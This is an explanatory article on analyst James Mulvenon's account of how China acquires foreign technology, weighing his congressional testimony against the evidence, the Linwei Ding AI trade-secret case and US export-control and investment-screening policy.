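# James Mulvenon on how China acquires AI and other advanced technology, and on US export controls

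## Who is James Mulvenon, and how does he say China acquires technology?

James Mulvenon is an American analyst of China who specializes in its armed forces, its hackers and how it obtains foreign technology. For about thirty years he has led teams that read Chinese-language records for the US government and for companies, and he has told Congress several times what he concludes from them. He says the Chinese state runs a system for acquiring foreign technology, that much of it operates openly, and that spying is only one part of it. He thinks the United States should enforce tighter limits on what it sells to China, scrutinize Chinese investment more closely and do more to support its own industry. American controls now cover the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so his argument has become part of the debate over AI policy.

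### Career and clients

Mulvenon trained as a Chinese linguist. He earned a bachelor's degree in China studies at the University of Michigan, studied Communist Party history at Fudan University in Shanghai, and wrote a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the rise and fall of the Chinese military's international business empire. These details come from *James Mulvenon*, a biographical note by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

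Mulvenon has spent much of his career at government contractors. At Defense Group, Inc., he ran a team of nearly twenty linguists with security clearances who did open-source research for the government, according to an earlier note, USCC's *Dr. James Mulvenon*. (Open-source research draws intelligence from public material, such as procurement notices, patents and company records.) At SOS International (SOSi), a defense contractor in Reston, Virginia, his team grew to more than forty-five people, and its customers included corporations. When SOSi formally launched its open-source unit, the Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), with Mulvenon as director, it offered the unit's services to Fortune 500 companies as well as the government (SOSi, 2021). He next worked at Peraton Labs, a communications research company, according to the Hertog Foundation's *James Mulvenon*. By 2025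 he was chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *James Mulvenon*.

Pamir sells advice on the risks of dealing with China. *FBI veteran joins Pamir Consulting*, a company announcement that ran in Brilliance Security Magazine, offered universities help with federal research-security rules and companies help in choosing Chinese partners. Pamir's president, a former CIA officer, spoke of the benefits of investing in China as well as the risks, and the firm was not urging its clients to leave. Still, a firm like this gains customers when Washington tightens its rules and when executives grow more worried. Mulvenon's employers also sell the kind of open-source intelligence that he tells Congress is uniquely valuable against China. He may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to care more about the records behind his claims than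 about his standing as an expert.

His best-known work is *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), written with William Hannas and Anna Puglisi, who were then in government. *Chinese Industrial Espionage* spends seven chapters on matters such as China's use of published sources, its technology-transfer organizations and its students abroad before it covers spies and hackers. Arturo Munoz, who reviewed the book in 2015 for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called it the most thorough account to date but found the title misleading, because so much of the book describes arrangements that anyone can look up. One such arrangement is the hiring of foreign experts, about 440,000 of whom worked in China each year, half of them from the West and Japan.

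The book disputes a popular belief that Chinese intelligence relies on masses of amateurs (a "thousand grains of sand") and prefers agents of Chinese descent, arguing that Chinese officers recruit and pay agents much as other services do. Munoz's one objection was that the book played down China's use of students, business travelers and visiting scientists in addition to ordinary tradecraft. By 2022 Mulvenon was putting such people in a separate category.

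### The controls and what they cover

Most of the policy dispute concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, Matt Brazil (2025) gives the examples of precision machine tools that can shape prosthetics or missile nose cones, and supercomputers that can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear test. The United States restricts such goods through export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government license to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods.

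BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive US technology without a license. Being listed does not always mean a ban. In December 2020 BIS added Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. The law firm WSGR explained that BIS would judge most license applications for SMIC case by case and would presume refusal only for items needed solely to make the most advanced chips, at the 10-nanometer generation and below.

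The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export controls beyond American exporters to some goods made abroad with US technology. Barrett (2020) reported in *Fortune* that from May 2020, the rule barred any company from selling chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, if US technology was used at any stage of production. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had to give up Huawei, its largest customer, because it used American equipment.

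A separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), reviews foreign investments for security risks, for instance when a Chinese fund wants to buy an American chip designer.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defense research and industry so that each can use the other's technology. The policy makes it harder for an American licensing officer to distinguish a civilian customer from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. BIS cited both the policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military-linked organizations as grounds for listing the company, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020).

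### What China does in the open

Mulvenon gave his most concise account of how China acquires technology to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. His written statement, *Threats to US National Security* (2022), is dated March 11, but the committee's official transcript, *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022), dates the hearing May 11. He told the senators that he was speaking in a personal capacity, not for his company or his sponsors in the intelligence agencies.

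Mulvenon started with policies that Beijing publishes. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had said in a speech that the state must decide which technologies to develop alone, which to develop with partners, and which, in Mulvenon's paraphrase, to "induce or co-opt from abroad". Industrial plans such as Made in China 2025 put this into practice. The state provides money through sources such as a national fund for integrated circuits, along with tax holidays, cheap land and low-interest credit. Most of the subsidy goes to "national champions" (his example is Huawei), companies that the ministries pick to replace foreign firms in China and then abroad.

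When a foreign firm wants to sell in China, Mulvenon told the hearing, a regulator directs it into a joint venture with a national champion. The champion learns the technology, pushes its partner out of the Chinese market, and then competes with it in the rest of the world. He argues that China's laws on monopolies, cybersecurity, espionage, terrorism and national security give the regulator more leverage because they define national security so broadly. Officials also pressure companies by letting their staff read an unpublished draft regulation and then taking it back, which leaves the company with nothing to show its own government.

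Mulvenon says China also uses technical standards as a trade weapon. If China gets its own specification for wireless security or 5G adopted, the firms that already build to it have a head start. "Buy local" rules shut foreign sellers out of purchases. China's One Belt, One Road infrastructure program commits other countries to Chinese power grids, telecom networks and payment systems.

Mulvenon's evidence for the pressure on foreign companies relies heavily on the companies' side of the dispute. Five of the statement's twenty-two footnotes cite publications of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that are complaining. Brazil describes a similar mixture of legal and illegal methods but puts more emphasis on foreign companies' willingness to cooperate. Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, began working with the surveillance company Hikvision in 2005 on a hard drive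 for surveillance footage, and Brazil says the prospect of Chinese revenue attracts such firms. Mulvenon partly concedes the point, writing that the transfer of technology is "not entirely their fault".

Dewey Murdick, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified alongside Mulvenon and partly disagreed with him about standards. Murdick told the senators that China had modeled its standards campaign on the United States' success in shaping standards for aerospace and satellite navigation. If so, China is doing what large technological powers do, and the complaint has to rest on its methods.

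When Senator Angus King asked whether central planning might stifle the growth that private business had brought, Mulvenon agreed. He said he had been "stunned by the retrogression" of the past decade, as Beijing turned back to state enterprises and reined in its own technology companies.

### Four covert channels

Besides the published policies, Mulvenon lists four kinds of what he calls "illicit and non-traditional collection". One is cyber espionage, which he describes as government-directed and "planetary-scale". Another is technology espionage, the older practice of stealing through people. His statement gives no cases, but Brazil describes two. Chi Mak and family members took Navy propulsion technology from the company Power Paragon and passed it to the PLA, in a scheme that ran from at least 1983. Mak's associate Greg Chung supplied Boeing's design secrets on the Space Shuttle and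 the C-17 transport aircraft.

Non-traditional collection means gathering technology through scientists, students, associations and businesses instead of professional spies. Mulvenon's example is Thousand Talents, one of many Chinese programs that offer experts abroad money or jobs to bring their knowledge to China.

The last of the four channels combines hacking with human infiltration. Mulvenon quotes the USCC's 2016 annual report, which described hackers and insiders taking intellectual property from the same American company, after which the company loses value and a Chinese buyer acquires it cheaply. The commission wrote only that China "appears to be" doing this, and Mulvenon added no case of his own, so this channel has the least support of the four in his statement.

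The list has no separate entry for smuggling and diversion, in which a buyer or broker lies about who will use the goods. Both matter a good deal for export controls, and Brazil puts them first in his account. In one of his cases, a Californian named Philip Cheng brokered a sale of military night-vision equipment to China with shipping papers that pointed to Taiwan. Brazil took that case from a chapter by Mulvenon, so Mulvenon certainly knew of the practice and may have counted it as technology espionage. The two men's accounts are therefore not wholly independent.

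Mulvenon writes that any one of these policies or channels would be a problem by itself, but that their "simultaneous and often coordinated implementation", with the leadership's backing, is unprecedented. Different channels carry different kinds of knowledge. A stolen blueprint or piece of source code leaves out what its makers knew but never wrote down, and an expert on a talent program can supply that knowledge, which he called "the mortar between the bricks" at the hearing. Channels can also replace one another. He said that once Americans had noticed the pressure to hand over technology inside China, Chinese investors set up new operations in the United States, where the technology was. Brazil reports a similar shift later, when smuggling became popular again after Washington tightened its controls. If this pattern holds, a government that closes one channel at a time will keep losing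 technology through others.

The evidence for this kind of substitution is better than the evidence for coordination. Many agencies and companies can respond to the same plan and subsidies without anyone directing a particular theft, and the 2022 statement does not trace any one technology from a Chinese plan, through its acquisition, to a Chinese product. Acquiring a technology also doesn't mean mastering it. Brazil quotes Long Guoqiang, of a research center under China's cabinet, complaining that the country imported technology and paid no attention to absorbing it. A popular joke described China as importing technology, falling behind, and then doing both again. Brazil thinks this began to change with the five-year plans of 2011 to 2020, which stressed improving on what China had imported.

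### Reading the Chinese record

Mulvenon says he can see most of this in public Chinese-language documents, including the national strategies and the papers that put them into effect. To follow what happens next, his analysts use procurement bids and tenders, corporate and investment records, patents, court proceedings, technical journals and résumés. For example, a tender may show what a military unit wants to buy, and a patent or résumé may link a company's engineer to a defense institute.

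Mulvenon thinks such material is nearly enough for a deep understanding of both the strategies and the individual transactions, but he says the United States lacks people to read it. Official translations are rare, and he told the senators that China treats its language as a "first layer of crypto". Murdick testified at the same hearing that China employs more than 60,000 people to collect and analyze open sources on science and technology, and he knew of no American effort that could match it. Mulvenon's own method of studying China is much like the one recommended in a manual on sale in Beijing in 1991. The manual, which Munoz quotes, advised readers to gather public material "a drop at a time" until the outline of a secret appeared.

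By 2022 China's Data Security Law had made the databases harder to reach from abroad, and Mulvenon wrote that analysts now needed more sophisticated methods, which he did not describe. Plans also tend to disappear from the Chinese internet once people discuss them in English. Officials presumably remove what embarrasses or exposes them most, so the most useful documents may be the most likely to be missing. Outsiders cannot use his 2022 statement to test the method, because it cites English-language reports and translated laws but none of the tenders or patents that he recommends.

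The chipmaker SMIC is a better example. In 2020, while Mulvenon was at SOSi, its analysts published a report on the company. CIRA summarized the report as finding "a variety of ties" between SMIC and China's defense sector, including a continuing relationship with CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics. SOSi later added that several defense universities were doing research with SMIC chips. SMIC denied any relationship with the military, and Chinese state media carried its statement in CGTN's *China's top chipmaker denies ties with military* (2020). By then the Pentagon was considering blacklisting SMIC, and a *Washington Post* story, excerpted in SOSi's *U.S. considers cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer*, cited the report. The Commerce Department blacklisted SMIC that December.

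SOSi emphasizes the order of events in its publicity, but that order does not establish how much officials relied on the report. If a defense university's paper names an SMIC chip, its researchers very probably had one. The paper alone does not establish whether SMIC sold it to them or knew what they wanted it for, or whether such a chip ever went into a weapon. SMIC's denial also deserves little weight, given what the company stood to lose.

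US agencies disagree about which Chinese companies count as military. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping US lists seek to restrict trade investment that support Chinese military* (2021) compared the US lists that exclusively target China's military. Only 20 of the 86 organizations appeared on every list, even though the lists had similar criteria.

The sharpest doubt about open sources came from another witness at the 2022 hearing, Nazak Nikakhtar, who had led the Commerce Department's work on CFIUS. She recalled staying in the office until three in the morning to search public sources for the real owners of companies behind investments. She sometimes found very good data, but it never took her "across the finish line". An overworked official's searches are not a fair test of what forty-five trained linguists could do. But her question was also harder than most of Mulvenon's, because a ministry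 publishes its industrial plan so that companies will follow it, while an investor who hides behind a chain of funds is trying not to be found. Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised the subject, wanted a law requiring such investors to identify themselves. Murdick proposed starting with the open record and using classified sources to fill its gaps.

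## What does he say about talent programs and research security, and does the evidence bear him out?

Thousand Talents, the best known of China's talent programs, began in 2008, but the idea of recruiting experts abroad is much older. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, describes a 1950 letter in which a Chinese scientists' association asked colleagues in the United States to come home. Mulvenon treats talent programs as one part of a larger state apparatus, which he described to the Senate Judiciary Committee on December 12, 2018.

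### The 2018 testimony

In *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*, Mulvenon (2018) told senators that China's informal transfers of technology are a far more serious threat than the hackers and spies who dominate public discussion. By his account, China had quietly enacted some two dozen laws creating a state-run system for these transfers. The system sponsors laboratories in China that rely entirely on what compatriots working abroad tell them. It also keeps databases of foreigners it has co-opted and pays people who supply innovations.

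The program relies heavily on short visits. A scientist travels from the United States at the Chinese government's expense, explains technical work at a scripted event, hears what China wants to know, and returns to an American job (the "base") to learn more before the next visit. Mulvenon called the program "indistinguishable from state-run espionage".

He said that many Sino-American "cooperation" groups in the United States help with these transfers, and he counted about 90 such groups worldwide, with hundreds to thousands of members each. Members lecture in China, guide projects there and receive "shopping lists" from Chinese organizations. Chinese officials, some posted to diplomatic missions, support and direct the groups based in America. The knowledge goes to 180 "Pioneering Parks for Overseas Chinese Scholars", 160 "Innovation Service Centers" and 276 national technology-transfer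 organizations in China, where he said it becomes products and weapons.

Mulvenon's central argument is that, whether or not a transfer is legal, American regulators have "no visibility" into what leaves the country, who owns it, or whether it is or should be under export restriction. Customs officers can inspect a crate, but they have nothing to inspect when someone gives a lecture in Shanghai. If the lecture's subject is not on a control list, the lecturer generally needs no permission to give it.

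This is a reasonable worry, but if nobody can see what leaves, Mulvenon cannot say how much leaves or how valuable it is. He counts laws, groups and buildings. Those counts are good evidence that China has invested heavily in bringing foreign knowledge home, but they don't show how much American technology the 180 parks hold.

### Sources and remedies

Mulvenon told the committee that his points came from peer-reviewed research in Chinese-language open sources and that investigative journalists had corroborated them. His statement has two endnotes. One cites his own 2013 book, *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, and the other reads, in full, "(Cite Didi and Ed's four articles.)" This is a drafting note left in the final text, so readers cannot tell which articles he meant or what they corroborated.

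None of the counts has its own source or date. If they come from the book, they were at least five years old when he presented them. Part of the text was evidently old, because it describes Keith Alexander as the director of the National Security Agency, a post he had left in 2014. Mulvenon quoted Alexander's description of cyber espionage as the "greatest transfer of wealth in human history". But the security firm FireEye had since recorded a fall in break-ins by China-backed hackers, from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016, according to ITIF, which thinks the hacking continued. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, who testified on the same panel, wrote in *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2018) that the evidence gave "a very unclear picture" of how much China had cut back.

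The counts of parks and centers may still be right. A park meant to attract returning scholars is unlikely to be secret, so someone who reads Chinese could check the counts, but Mulvenon gave the senators no way to do so.

His remedies were also general. He asked for a "comprehensive effort across the three branches of government", working with the private sector and focused on "specific executive orders, legislation and regulatory measures", but he named none. A week later senators sent written questions to witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing, *China’s Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States* (2018), has replies from Cheng and two government officials but none from Mulvenon. CIRA, his own research center, wrote in its summary that he and the other experts made policy recommendations, but it listed none of them. He has been far more specific about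 export controls and investment screening.

### "Fifth column" and the China Initiative

Mulvenon described the groups in the United States whose declared purpose is to "serve" China as a "fifth column of de facto agents". A fifth column is a group that secretly helps an enemy from within. By his figures, the groups have large memberships, and he said most members are expatriate Chinese, although China was starting to recruit more widely. He did not estimate how many members had ever passed on anything they should not have. Some members of Chinese engineering associations presumably joined to meet other Chinese engineers. Because he also set aside the question of legality, his label covers members who lecture on published work as well as those who steal blueprints.

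The label "fifth column" fits poorly with his 2013 book, which disputed the belief that China spies through masses of ethnic Chinese amateurs. He could reply that the book was describing China's spy services when it made that argument, while his testimony concerned a separate bureaucracy for technology transfer. Even so, a senator who heard the label would probably have formed the impression that the book tried to correct.

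The Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the month before the hearing. The Wire China, a news magazine, says the initiative's prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed and drew criticism from rights groups. Several of the best-known cases did not allege theft. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Chinese university while he worked on NASA grants, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. They charged Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on similar grounds and dropped the case in January 2022. The Biden administration ended the initiative that year and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways.

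These failures suggest that a tie to a Chinese institution is a poor guide to who has committed a crime, and Mulvenon's 2018 statement mostly documents such ties. The failures do not prove that no technology was leaving the country.

The campaign also did harm. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities and found widespread fear, which led many to consider leaving the country or giving up on federal grants. They also traced the addresses on published papers and found a steady rise in the number of such scientists moving from the United States back to China. Better pay and laboratories in China, and the pandemic, may explain part of the rise. But if the investigations caused some of it, they worked against their own purpose, because a scientist who moves back takes the same unwritten knowledge that a talent program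 pays for.

### The case for stricter security

Defenders of tighter rules point to cases that involved both a talent program and a theft. The clearest case ITIF describes is that of Yu Long, who worked at the United Technologies Research Center and won a place in Thousand Talents after expressing interest in 2013. As part of the application, the Chinese side asked for documents to back up Long's claims, and these came from Long's American employer. Federal agents arrested Long in November 2014 while Long was on the way to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Long later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

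Xiaorong You, a principal engineer at Coca-Cola, took secrets about coatings for food packaging that had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. A Chinese company agreed to employ her and to help her win Thousand Talents and provincial awards, and the venture received millions of dollars in Chinese grants. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

Such cases show that talent programs have rewarded theft, and in Long's case encouraged it, but not how often this happens. ITIF cites a 2019 press count of 600 recruits from the Thousand Talents program at US companies, and it discusses only a few thieves. Prosecutors surely miss some, so the true share could be much higher than the convictions suggest, but nobody has measured it. Mulvenon's later remarks don't help to estimate it. In October 2025 he told *The Times* that he was getting "an enormous number of very sophisticated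 LinkedIn requests" from young Chinese women, but the anecdote, relayed in The Tribune's *How China and Russia use 'sex warfare' to steal secrets*, doesn't establish who sent them.

ITIF has better support for its claim that scrutiny drove the programs out of sight. China took a list of Thousand Talents members off the internet, references to the program disappeared, and a new National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan replaced it. The new plan's application guide lists technical staff and managers in senior posts at well-known international companies among the people to be recruited. This supports Mulvenon's complaint about visibility and also means a rule that names one program will soon be out of date.

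Congress based its rules on conduct instead. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told federal research agencies to keep their own staff out of foreign talent programs altogether. Researchers who seek federal grants must certify that they do not belong to a "malign" one, meaning a program backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that demands such things as unauthorized transfers of intellectual property or a concealed appointment. The law generally does not restrict open conferences or scholarly publication, so it covers much less than the activity Mulvenon described in 2018. Its restrictions also come with federal research money, and much of the most valuable AI work takes place in companies that do not need that money.

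### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding was an engineer at one of those companies, Google, which he joined in 2019. He worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. In May 2022 he spoke with Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup that wanted a chief technology officer. That month he also began uploading Google's files to a personal account. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. The pasting removed the identifying details that Google's monitoring software looked for.

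That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library and whether confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that they applied to the documents but that "knowledge is not" covered once a person has left the job. An engineer can lawfully take much general expertise to a new employer, and Mulvenon said regulators never see this kind of transfer.

Ding left Rongshu in 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. At an investors' event in Beijing that November, he showed a slide with a promise to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Around early December he applied to a talent program run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. In the application, quoted in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he said he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched the international level.

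The application is good evidence that Ding knew what the Chinese state wanted and hoped to gain by supplying it. But he applied about a year and a half after his first uploads, so it is poor evidence that the program caused the theft. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. They did show that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. A defense expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

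In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, concluded in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that he had stolen "on behalf of the Chinese government". But on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. He let the trade-secret counts stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

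Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The uploads had ended by then. Prosecutors could have argued that the December download was a new theft, but Courthouse News reported that Chhabria told them they had not made that argument to the jury.

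Ding's acquittal did not depend on whether Beijing had directed him. In *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit held that prosecutors need not prove that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the activity. It upheld the conspiracy conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, because the evidence showed that he meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled.

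Mulvenon had told the Senate that non-traditional espionage "is not done randomly by overzealous individuals acting on their own". Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. One case cannot refute a claim about a system, and an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge. But the jury saw Ding's chat messages, draft applications and pitch slides, which mostly show a man trying to get rich. They fit a more modest version of Mulvenon's argument, in which the state advertises rewards and ambitious people respond without instructions.

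The evidence better supports his point about visibility. Google logged about 3 trillion data points a day on its employees and still missed Ding's early uploads. An intern swiped Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. When Google noticed one batch of files in December 2023, an investigator had Ding sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Google learned of the startup only when an outsider told it about the Beijing presentation, and a regulator would have had even less chance of noticing.

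The case also revived the complaint about profiling. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which comprised five Chinese entities, according to MLex's *Former Google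 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* and Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

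## What does he want from export controls and investment screening?

Mulvenon's most detailed proposals concern transfers that the government can stop in advance, such as the sale of a machine or a whole company. In the Linwei Ding case, by contrast, the files had left Google before anyone there questioned him. Mulvenon set out most of these proposals in January 2021, a week after President Biden took office, in an essay for the defense website War on the Rocks.

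### The 2021 essay

In *A World Divided*, Mulvenon (2021) wrote that the open technology market of the Obama years was gone and that two rival spheres were replacing it. In China's sphere, companies under open or hidden state control built for a protected home market and for export, and people lived with Huawei networks, Alipay payments and dense surveillance. The other sphere included most of the developed democracies and ran largely on Western equipment and platforms. It was looser because the United States and Europe disagreed about privacy, hate speech and surveillance. The two spheres also depended on each other, since much Chinese technology relied on Western components and patents, and factories in China assembled most of the West's hardware.

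He argued that what is good for Silicon Valley's or Wall Street's quarterly numbers is no longer necessarily good for American industry in the long run. The essay gives no examples, but three years earlier, in *CFIUS Reform*, Mulvenon (2018) gave the Senate Banking Committee several. In one, the chip designer AMD licensed a high-performance processor design to Chinese companies that, he said, did supercomputing work for the military. At the same time, AMD was receiving millions of US taxpayer dollars to develop similar technology for the Department of Energy. A company in that position is paid now, but much of the later harm falls on other people.

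He wanted the US to invest at home in research, workers and supply chains while protecting what it already has. He hedged this more than his testimony to Congress might suggest. He wrote that the first Trump administration may have diagnosed the problem correctly but neglected allies and overreached in many areas. He said the rivalry with China was "not a second Cold War" and that the two economies would stay deeply connected. He also warned that sanctions, CFIUS reviews or research spending sometimes work better than export controls.

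He did not say how an official should choose among them. He came closer at the 2022 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, where he agreed with General Paul Selva, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the country cannot protect everything and should focus on protecting semiconductors, because the other advanced technologies depend on them.

### A new job for BIS

Mulvenon wanted BIS to put the country's long-term economic health ahead of companies' near-term profits. He thought the view of export controls as a narrow means of stopping weapons proliferation was outdated. Hull (2023), who had led BIS under Trump, described how the Entity List had already expanded from people involved in proliferation to large multinationals, including Huawei and more than 100 related entities.

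Nazak Nikakhtar, the former Commerce official who testified with Mulvenon in 2022, thought BIS was still far too lenient. She recalled that it had approved or returned without action 99.1 percent of license applications in about 2018 or 2019. That figure overstates the approval rate because it includes applications returned without a decision.

BIS has since moved much closer to his position. In October 2022 it restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole, not just for listed companies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. But the government has not settled what the controls are for. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing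 them robustly, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

He also wanted controls to be part of a plan to rebuild American industry. "Industrial policy is a 16-letter word, not a four-letter word," he told the senators in 2022, and he cited the interstate highways as a precedent. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August, came close to what he wanted. It provided about $52 billion for semiconductors and barred companies that took the subsidies from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

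### Allies and "sharp carrots"

Some 40 countries have coordinated their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996. Members agree on common control lists by consensus, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Mulvenon called the arrangement "too big, too diffuse" and preferred small groups, each formed around one technology. Talks on chips, for example, would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines.

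Wassenaar's members could still agree on some controls. In December 2019 they unanimously added some 50 points on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, according to Layton's *SMIC Is One Of Many Semiconductor Fabs With Ties To China’s Military*. But Russia is a member, and the consensus rule gives it a veto. Layton, who favors restricting Chinese chipmakers, also noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for 90 percent of chipmaking equipment. Those three governments can therefore restrict most of the supply without Wassenaar, and in 2023 the Dutch and the Japanese introduced equipment controls of their own. Small groups may suit newer technologies less well. Senator Mark Warner objected that it is hard to tell which countries to include while a technology is still developing.

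Mulvenon wanted to use "sharp carrots" to reward allies that matched American controls and discourage those that let others bear the cost. He did not say what the carrots were. Washington exempts key allies from some of the rules it applies to foreign-made goods, and McGuire (2025) told Congress he would press those allies by suspending the exemptions until they adopt fully matching restrictions.

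Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, pointed to a limit on this kind of pressure. Allies need new legal powers to control goods and services that the four main international export-control regimes do not cover, and they will impose new kinds of controls only if they believe their own security requires it. A threat can get a government to negotiate, but the government would still need a law and licensing officers to apply the controls.

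### Investment screening

The essay recommended that Congress let CFIUS examine joint ventures and give it more money and staff. Mulvenon had argued for this in 2018, when the Senate was considering the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). He told the Banking Committee that Beijing had learned from the deals CFIUS stopped, and that Chinese investors had turned from buying American companies to joint ventures and minority stakes, which usually fell outside CFIUS's authority. IBM had licensed parts of a server-chip design to Chinese partners, and Qualcomm was developing server chips in a joint venture that the Chinese government subsidized.

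Opponents replied that export controls already covered such transfers. Mulvenon thought those controls were too narrow because they apply to particular products and even particular features. A company can remove the controlled feature and still transfer, in his example, 70 percent of the latest technology, leaving China to close the gap. Once a venture is running in China, its American engineers come under pressure to help their partner get around the remaining limits. He compared this to a car dealer who fits a speed limiter that the owner removes at home. The control lists also lag behind new technology, and know-how can leak when a company changes owners.

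One of his examples does not fit well with his argument that the rules were too weak. He said the government had licensed United Technologies to sell attack-helicopter software to Chinese defense companies, but his footnote cites a Justice Department announcement that a subsidiary had pleaded guilty to criminal charges, which suggests that a company broke the rules.

The other three witnesses all had reservations about the bill, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018), a law firm's account of the hearing. Scott Kupor, who chaired the venture capital industry's association, said passive investors in a fund get no access to the technology of the companies it backs, and that start-ups need foreign money. Christopher Padilla of IBM and the economist Gary Hufbauer said reviews of outbound deals would duplicate export controls and put American multinationals at a disadvantage. Padilla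 wanted better lists of sensitive technology and more coordination with allies. IBM had an obvious interest, since Mulvenon was criticizing one of its deals. Mulvenon answered that nobody can reliably identify a dual-use technology in advance. That is a fair objection to lists, but the same difficulty makes it harder for CFIUS to know which deals to stop.

Congress compromised with FIRRMA, which became law in August 2018. It extended CFIUS reviews to some minority stakes and introduced filing fees to help pay for the reviews. The joint-venture language was dropped in committee, and American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* explained that its removal left those ventures to export controls. Ashooh (2022), a former Commerce official, later defended that division of labor and warned against defining national security too broadly, arguing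 that "if everything is a threat, then nothing is".

Mulvenon was glad that FIRRMA had passed but regretted what it left out. In 2022 he backed a bill by Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey to screen American investment abroad, and he especially liked that it would not wait for allies. This seems at odds with his criticism of Trump for neglecting allies, but acting alone is easier to defend for investment than for equipment, because Washington doesn't need allies' help to police American capital as it does with Dutch machines.

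A later Cornyn–Casey measure, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, passed the Senate 91–6 in July 2023, as Casey recalled in FDD's *Bolstering American Economic Statecraft* (2023). Biden issued an executive order on the subject that August. The resulting Treasury rules, which took effect in January 2025, forbid some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress put the program into law and extended it to more technologies, including hypersonic systems.

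The Treasury program covers certain joint ventures, so Mulvenon got part of what he wanted, though not through CFIUS. The program does not cover a company that only licenses a design to a Chinese customer, as IBM did, so licensing of that kind is still left to export controls.

### SMIC

Mulvenon's last major request was for full use of the Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Officials need evidence about a company to list it, and his analysts at SOS International tried to provide that evidence about the chipmaker SMIC. He also wanted a national framework for data. The Justice Department has since restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China.

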